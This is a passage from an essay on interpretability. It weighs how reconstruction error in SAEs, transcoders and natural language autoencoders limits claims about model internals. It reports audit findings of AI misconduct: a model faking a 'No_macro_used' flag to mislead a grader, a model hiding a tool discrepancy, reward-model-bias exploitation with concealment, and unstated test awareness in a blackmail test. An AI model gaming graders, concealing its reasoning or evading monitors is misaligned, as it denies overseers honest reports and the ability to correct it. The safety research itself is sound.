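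Keeping the error can also lead an analyst to dismiss a feature that matters. Suppose a model computes a signal of strength 1, which triggers a behaviour whenever it is above 0.2. The code captures 0.7 of the signal in one feature, and the residual error holds the other 0.3. If the analyst deletes the feature and keeps the error, the signal falls to 0.3, which is still enough to trigger the behaviour. The analyst concludes that the feature is irrelevant, although it carries most of the signal.

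Deleting only the error leaves 0.7, and the behaviour also continues. Each part is enough to trigger the behaviour without the other, so testing them separately makes neither look necessary.

The analyst could also insert the feature into a prompt that lacks the signal. The threshold determines whether deletion or insertion gives the wrong impression.

| Threshold | Delete the feature, keep the error (signal 0.3) | Insert the feature elsewhere (signal 0.7) |
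|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Behaviour continues, so the feature looks irrelevant | Behaviour appears |
| 0.5 | Behaviour stops | Behaviour appears |
| 0.8 | Behaviour stops | Behaviour doesn't appear, so the feature looks irrelevant |

An analyst who runs both tests will see that they disagree in the first and last rows. Swapping the whole activation is another safeguard. If the swap stops the behaviour but deleting the feature doesn't, something outside the feature must be able to sustain the behaviour. Neither safeguard requires a better code, because the analyst has the complete activation and can edit it directly.

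If the missing 0.3 lies along the feature's own direction, as it would with shrinkage, the analyst can remove it by deleting everything along that direction from $h$, not just the part in the code. But this also deletes anything other features contribute along that direction, and superposition makes such contributions likely. If the missing part lies along a direction that the dictionary lacks, the analyst can show that it exists but can't say what it is. A lossless code would at least list both parts, so the analyst could delete them together.

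### Error nodes in circuits

When researchers trace a behaviour through many features and layers, they need to record the influence of the errors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treat the residual error as part of the model's computation. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They then drew the model as a graph where each node is a feature or a residual error at one position in the text. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

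To measure a node's importance, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output measure $m$ was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The node's *indirect effect* is the change in $m$ when the node takes its value from the second prompt while the model reads the first. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

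$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}}),$$

where $a$ is the node's value. This was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects in early layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values.

The most important nodes form a circuit. Marks and colleagues tested a circuit by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale where 0 is the performance with every node averaged and 1 is the full model's. On subject–verb agreement, SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison is biased in favour of the SAE circuits, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector that may contain a lot of information. Removing the error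 nodes for the residual stream badly hurt the model's performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

They also tried the reverse, deleting the circuit and keeping everything else. Deleting a few features eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with every residual error left in place. This is the opposite of the 0.7 and 0.3 example. The errors mattered to the model in general, but on this task they didn't contain enough of the signal to make up for the missing features.

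A circuit small enough for people to read in full may explain much less. For a case study of sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues used a stricter cut-off to keep the number of nodes manageable. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and preserved 21% of the model's performance.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) scaled this approach up to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a sparse code trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from the residual stream. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

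Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy prompts, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

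A model whose outputs differ from the original's half the time is a poor guide to it. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing error at every layer and position, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. This *local replacement model* matches the original's outputs exactly, but only because the researchers added the missing error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the errors are specific to it.

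An *attribution graph* shows how the features of the local replacement model influence one another and the output. The errors appear as *error nodes*, which have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a researcher who traces a cause back to one can't trace it any further.

Two scores measure how often this happens, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives short definitions of both. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt's tokens rather than from errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. *Replacement* is the share of influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt without passing through an error. For a representative graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With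 a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement scores differ so much because a longer path has more chances to pass through an error node. If 80% of the input to every node comes from non-error nodes, a path of $\ell$ steps avoids errors about $0.8^\ell$ of the time. In another example from the same paper, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. With these lengths, the predicted replacement scores are $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual figures. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so some of the agreement may be luck.

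These scores are for full graphs, which can have millions of arrows. To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count the discarded nodes as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default setting's 55 nodes, and 0.58 for 27 nodes. Much of what the smaller graphs omit was in the code but was pruned to keep them readable.

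On some prompts the errors hide nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written in scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They point out that the transcoder would do better on more typical text. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts like this.

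Even a perfect code for the MLPs would have left some graphs incomplete, because the method took the attention patterns as given. When Haiku was asked which of three options was the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "B". The graph didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as the right year, since that depended on the attention patterns. Anthropic has since extended the method to attention.

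### Later figures

Other groups have reported higher scores on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also reports replacement scores above 0.8 for its transcoders on GPT-2. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ, and prompts can affect the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for instance, both scores rose as conversations became longer.

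The CLT-Forge transcoders explained only 70–80% of the variance in the activations, so a graph can be 95% complete even when the code misses a fifth or more of that variance. Reducing the error still seems to help. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and found that completeness and replacement scores were higher when reconstruction error was lower.

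Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the type that Ameisen and colleagues used. The unexplained share was largest in the middle layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, it exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and allowing more active features there reduced it by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded tokens with unusually large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text. The OpenAI team found that reconstruction errors on such tokens were especially harmful in GPT-2 small.

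### Errors that build up across layers

A small loss at each layer can become a large one by the end of the network. If a code keeps 99% of a signal at each of 40 layers, and the losses compound, about 67% of the signal remains ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). At 95% per layer, only about 13% remains.

If researchers replace the whole residual stream at every layer, a signal written at layer 5 must pass through 35 more codes, and the losses multiply. If they replace only the MLP outputs, the residual stream still carries the signal past later layers, so the losses don't have to multiply. Errors can grow faster than the simple formula implies. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model each layer receives activations that earlier errors have already altered.

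Adding the errors back at every layer prevents this build-up as long as nobody edits anything. But when a researcher changes an early feature, the activations at later layers change, and in the original model their errors would too. The local replacement model holds these errors fixed, so it misses any effect that would have passed through them.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the consequences by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects on the activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the effects differed more in size than in direction. Larger dictionaries matched the direction slightly less well and the size clearly less well, despite their lower reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues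 suspect that much of the difference in size comes from holding the normalisation factors fixed, which a better code wouldn't change.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the graph's predictions with edits to the original model, where every later layer responds normally. When Ameisen and colleagues deleted features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order.) In their case studies, the edits usually had the expected effects, but the tests were coarse. The researchers typically changed several features at once and chose the layer where the edit had the most effect.

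### What does a claim about one behaviour require?

The argument against requiring exactness is that an explanation of one behaviour needs only the parts of the activation that affect it. An explanation of how a model chooses between "is" and "are" can leave out the sentence's topic, language and tone, even if these account for most of the activation's variance. Work on causal abstraction supports this view. Geiger and colleagues want simplifications that omit low-level detail, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

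Some of what a code reconstructs may not affect the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler code that keeps only the most active neurons in an MLP layer, around 50 per token. In Gemma 3, this code at first reconstructed the layer's output worse than a constant would. They then trained a linear map to correct its output. The corrected code still had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but it changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. Adding terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence.

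Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of the structure in transcoders is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Part of the simpler code's advantage may come from the linear map, which they trained partly to reduce KL divergence. An average over tokens can also hide structure that matters only in rare cases. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a high reconstruction error alone means an explanation is missing something important.

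Researchers can also confirm a causal claim without a complete code. To test whether some features are *necessary* for a behaviour, they change those features and keep everything else, including the residual error. To test whether the features are *sufficient*, they keep them and replace everything else, including the error, with values from another prompt. In both tests, researchers can treat the error as a single block without interpreting it. In the example with a threshold of 0.2, these tests would correctly show that the feature is sufficient but not necessary. The analyst wrongly concluded that the feature was irrelevant because it was not necessary.

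I think this argument works for claims that a feature contributes to a behaviour, but it is weaker for claims that nothing else does. Suppose an auditor claims that a model refused a request only because it recognised the harm. The model may also have suspected a test, and that suspicion could be in the residual error. The auditor can swap the error between prompts and see whether the refusals change. A change would show that the explanation left out a cause, but not which one. If no refusals change, the test still doesn't cover other kinds of prompt.

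## What has safety work achieved with codes that lose information?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic audited them with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. NLAs are a very lossy code, and the ones for which Anthropic has published figures explain only 60–80% of the variance. NLAs still helped researchers trace a strange behaviour to faulty training data and notice when a model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. People who think lossy codes are good enough for safety work rely mostly on results like these, nearly all of which show that something was present in a model.

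### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the *verbaliser*, writes text describing an activation, and the other, the *reconstructor*, converts that text back into an activation.

The verbaliser's fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, which is the vector that would normally represent that token at the model's input. The verbaliser then generates up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the generated text inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map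 (plus a constant) converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\Big],$$

where $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a text that the verbaliser AV writes about it, and AR is the reconstructor. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the text only has to capture its direction. Even an NLA with an FVE of 1 would therefore lose the activation's original length.

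Training can't begin with plain copies of the model, because a verbaliser that has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each shortened text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Opus 4.5 isn't given the activation, so the list is only an educated guess about it. The researchers fine-tune the verbaliser to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

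After the warm start, both models train on the reconstruction loss. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from the verbaliser's texts. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. Its reward is the negative squared error. For example, it might write four texts about one activation, with errors of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. The average is 0.40, so training makes the first two texts more likely and the last less likely. A KL divergence penalty limits how far the verbaliser's word choice can drift, which helps to keep the text readable.

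Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

This procedure does not reward the verbaliser for accuracy, and its texts often contain false details about the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens, and check their findings with other methods.

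### Does better reconstruction give more informative text?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and ran five tests on each. In each test, they had good reason to expect certain information in the activation, and checked whether a grader could recover it from the text. All three NLAs did better on the tests as their FVE rose, which suggests that lowering reconstruction error makes the text more useful.

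Some gains were small, though. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% over all of reinforcement learning. A warm start typically leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, so the text probably already contained most of what this test required when the code was still very poor. The remaining errors may have little to do with the code, because the activation might not contain the information or the grader might be unreliable.

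The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, but scored best on four of the five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the comparison is hard to interpret, because they used different target models and chose the training settings and budget separately for each. A more capable model may represent the relevant information more clearly, and a copy of it may also be better at putting that information into words. Either would raise the test scores without improving the reconstruction. FVE is also relative to the variance of each model's own activations, so the same figure can mean different things for different models. The result is a good reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE, but within a single model, the evidence still favours a higher FVE.

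### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because NLA texts mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

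The researchers then searched the NLA texts from five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language, for references to foreign languages. References to the eventual language appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to keep representing the user as really a native speaker of another language, so the researchers suspected it had learned from faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They found such examples in the training data.

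The missing variance did no harm here, because the NLA was used only to decide where to look. The evidence that the faulty examples existed came from the training data. Showing that they were the whole cause would require a further experiment, such as retraining without them.

Another case from the same audit relies partly on something the NLA did not find. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA texts, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem and later outweighed the tool's result.

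The NLA texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. They may well be right, because the earlier calculation is enough to explain the answer. But the evidence against a plan is weaker than the evidence for the calculation, which a second method confirmed. The case against a plan depends on a code that leaves out a fifth or more of the variance and might have left out the plan too.

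### Editing the text to test a cause

In the audit of Mythos Preview, NLA texts suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although its output never mentioned one. The prompt prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA texts described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

To check whether descriptions like this can identify a real cause, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but stated in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA text for one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the original activation:

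$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The text had therefore captured something that influenced the choice of number.

This procedure handles information loss much as keeping an SAE's residual error does. Whatever the text leaves out remains in $h$, and any error the reconstructor makes on both versions of the text cancels out. Overwriting the activation is riskier. In a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, the researchers edited the text to change a planned "rabbit" to "mouse". Adding the difference changed the rhyme about half the time, but replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour.

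The reward experiment is better evidence about the technique than about Opus 4.6, because small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

### Detecting awareness of a test

A safety test is only informative if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks artificial, and developers can take this *evaluation awareness* into account. This is harder when a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't write it down.

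One of Anthropic's tests gives a model a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because nobody can check such a text against what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make awareness of being tested more or less likely, and checked whether measured awareness rose or fell as expected. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, produced an NLA text for each token, and had an AI grader look for references to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 texts referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts.

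The measurements moved in the expected direction under all three changes:

- *Tests compared with real use.* The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, the grader flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.
- *Steering.* The researchers added or subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness in six evaluations. Adding it raised the measured rate in all six and subtracting it lowered the rate.
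- *Realism.* Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The comparison with staff transcripts is weaker than it looks, because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a clearer contrast. The NLA texts showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

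These results are good evidence that NLAs can detect unstated evaluation awareness, but the kind of awareness they detect is less clear. In some of the texts flagged for SWE-bench Verified, the only sign of awareness was a remark that the task matched that benchmark's format. A model could recognise the format without suspecting that anyone was checking its honesty.

The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the NLA-based rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it might be in a test. Sampling explains only part of this. If a 4,000-token response has 20 tokens about being tested, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But even tokens right beside such a statement produced texts with no sign of awareness.

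A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a model took a scenario to be real. In the Opus 4.6 audit, six of nine alignment tests had rates near zero, and awareness could have gone undetected in any of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which most teams found the planted goal, also provides a way to compare tools. The organisers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models, which score other models' responses during training, share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The organisers then trained the model to act on 47 of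 these preferences and to conceal why. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this model, based on Haiku 3.5, to an AI agent that could question it and use various tools. The agent won only if its report established that the model knew about these biases in reward models and was exploiting them, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

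Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found NLA texts describing this as a known reward-model bias.

SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual preferences, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected those preferences. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that didn't include the invented documents. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organisers' data and failed with one trained on other text.

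The NLA had an advantage because both its halves began as copies of the misaligned model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. The verbaliser might sometimes have drawn on this knowledge rather than on the activation. That wouldn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the result weaker evidence about how well NLAs read activations.

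A win rate of 12–15% is useful for finding a hidden objective when auditors can repeat the run. If the runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one win 72–80% of the time, compared with at most about 26% for agents without an NLA. The auditors would still have to pick out the correct report, but they could test it by questioning the model further. They would learn very little from a single run that found nothing.

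The choice of layer also matters. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific preferences but not reward-model bias. The winning agents used an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information. If they had used the two-thirds layer, as the researchers did in their five tests, they could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden objective.

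NLAs made little difference to the number of odd preferences the agents found. They raised the win rate of agents that could search the training data from every stage, but did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

### Detecting something researchers can already describe

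Researchers who know what they are looking for can use something much simpler than an NLA or an SAE. A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes

$$P(\text{concept present} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

from an activation $x$, with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. It reduces the whole activation to a single number. In a space of 2,048 dimensions with the variance spread evenly, that number would account for about 0.05% of the variance. As a code for the activation it is hopeless, but it may still be an excellent detector of the one concept it was trained on.

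Steering vectors are equally narrow. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but this was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared activations on a pair of prompts, one of which described a test, and subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

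In this example, a lossy method disproved a claim that the model didn't misbehave. The method couldn't establish that misbehaviour was absent, because the vector removed only part of the model's awareness, so the real rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%. The edit might also have caused some misbehaviour as a side effect, which Google DeepMind considers a central difficulty with experiments of this kind.

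SAEs didn't do better than the steering vector on this task. The Google DeepMind team, which had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, expected detectors built on SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for lay readers, reports that SAE-style methods generally failed to beat simpler ones at lie detection.

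An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't add information. It can only make a signal easier for a detector to find, and someone with enough labelled examples may not need that help.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that SAEs did well when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model and needed hypotheses, but lost to probes and steering vectors when researchers already had a concept in mind. *Position* uses the same distinction to explain why the literature on SAEs contains both successes and failures. The NLA results also fit this distinction, since researchers wouldn't have thought to train a probe for "this user is secretly Russian".

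The negative results count against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but these tasks clearly didn't require a complete code, since the methods that beat SAEs are even narrower. A defender of exactness could answer that probes use the complete activation, whereas the SAE discards some of it. With a lossless code, one could recover the activation and run the probe on it, so a detector built on the code could match any probe. That would remove the SAE's disadvantage but wouldn't provide a reason to prefer the code.

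### The case for a pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind's team argues that more interpretability researchers should work directly on practical safety problems, as it now does, instead of aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It calls its own and others' progress towards reverse-engineering disappointing, and says the error in SAEs shows no sign of going away. It also argues that reconstruction error was a bad target, because a perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but seems unrealistic, and nobody knows what researchers could do with an error that is smaller but not zero. The team thinks it learned little from improving reconstruction scores in early 2024 and much more from trying SAEs on specific tasks.

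The team now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Extracting the hidden objective in the auditing game is one example. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, and complicated ones only if those fail. It regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't call for it to stop, but wants to judge it by its results on tasks.

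This is not an argument that lossy codes can show a behaviour is absent. Nanda, who leads the team, criticises the field for fixating on narrow goals, such as completely reverse-engineering a model to be sure that it contains no deception. According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among many.

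Whether this is good enough depends on how independently the safeguards fail. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous models and fail independently, only 0.8% get past all three. But a model that recognises tests could defeat every safeguard that relies on its behaviour in tests. Interpretability would then have to catch the models that the others miss, so its own miss rate would matter a great deal.

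Anthropic, where much of the work on enumerating features began, has moved in a similar direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. By December 2026 the team had shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more general research on how models think. Its applied work now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

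Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than the shortcomings of SAEs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents.

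A lossy code can help an investigator, who starts with an incident and looks for its cause, as long as other evidence can confirm what the code suggests. A monitor, however, has to decide whether each conversation is safe, and people will treat a conversation that raises no alarm as harmless. Every conversation it lets through therefore involves a claim of absence. NLAs also take too much compute for large-scale monitoring, since they generate about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

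### The case for remaining ambitious

Some researchers think that a focus on near-term tasks will prevent the discoveries that matter most. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and worries that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work, which can reduce the risk substantially even if nothing "solves" the problem.

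Neither comment settles whether exact codes are worth pursuing. Some scientific breakthroughs were unplanned, but some long research programmes led nowhere, and the commenters offer no way to tell in advance which outcome to expect from work on exact codes.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's proposal, agrees with its general direction but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that think "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers can measure reconstruction error on any activation without first deciding which behaviours matter, which is an advantage over proxy tasks. But an explanation can just as easily achieve low reconstruction error while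 missing rare signals that matter.

Others think full understanding is more achievable than it appears. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can run experiments on a network that no biologist could run on an animal. But people design the training procedure, not the resulting weights, so networks are only partly comparable to other engineered systems.

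*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that networks' own neurons are mostly understandable, so researchers may not need a separate code at all. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an old image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them are.

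If he is right, researchers could study a layer's neurons directly, without a reconstruction and its residual error. The evidence for language models is less complete. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. That would leave roughly 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons without one. A neuron with a main meaning may also have others, and a label that omits them loses information even when the neuron's value is exact.

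Nanda replies in the same article that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if many neurons make sense individually. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve more than two neurons.

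## Does exact reconstruction make an explanation true?

Someone who reads a model's neurons directly loses nothing to reconstruction error but can still be wrong about what the neurons do, and the same is true of every exact code. Copying or rotating the activation gives an FVE of 1 but explains nothing. Exact codes that people can read are more likely to mislead than the resulting list of numbers, which nobody would mistake for an explanation.

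### The prompt as an exact code

The prompt is one of these codes, because of the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different activations. It holds with probability 1 over the random initial weights, even if we look only at the last token. To see how the proof works, fix two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and let

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2,$$

where $r(s;\theta)$ is the last-token activation when the model has weights $\theta$. The parts of a typical transformer are all smooth functions of a kind called real-analytic, so $g$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. This is easy, for example by making an attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where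 they differ. Training doesn't undo the result, because steps of gradient descent can't squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights into such a thin set.

Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovers the prompt from left to right. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm can find each token in turn by trying candidates until the model reproduces the observed activation. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the activations at every position. Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for this to future work.

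The theorem assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, or 65,536 bits if each number takes 16 bits. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation. This hardly matters in practice, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no such pair in their tests.

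More importantly, the theorem also applies to a model with random weights. Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 prime?" The prompt is an exact code for the activations, but we can't tell from it whether the model has computed that 91 is 7 × 13. The same prompt is also an exact code for the activations of an untrained model, which can't factor 91. To recover the activations from the prompt, we have to run the model, and its computation is what we wanted to explain.

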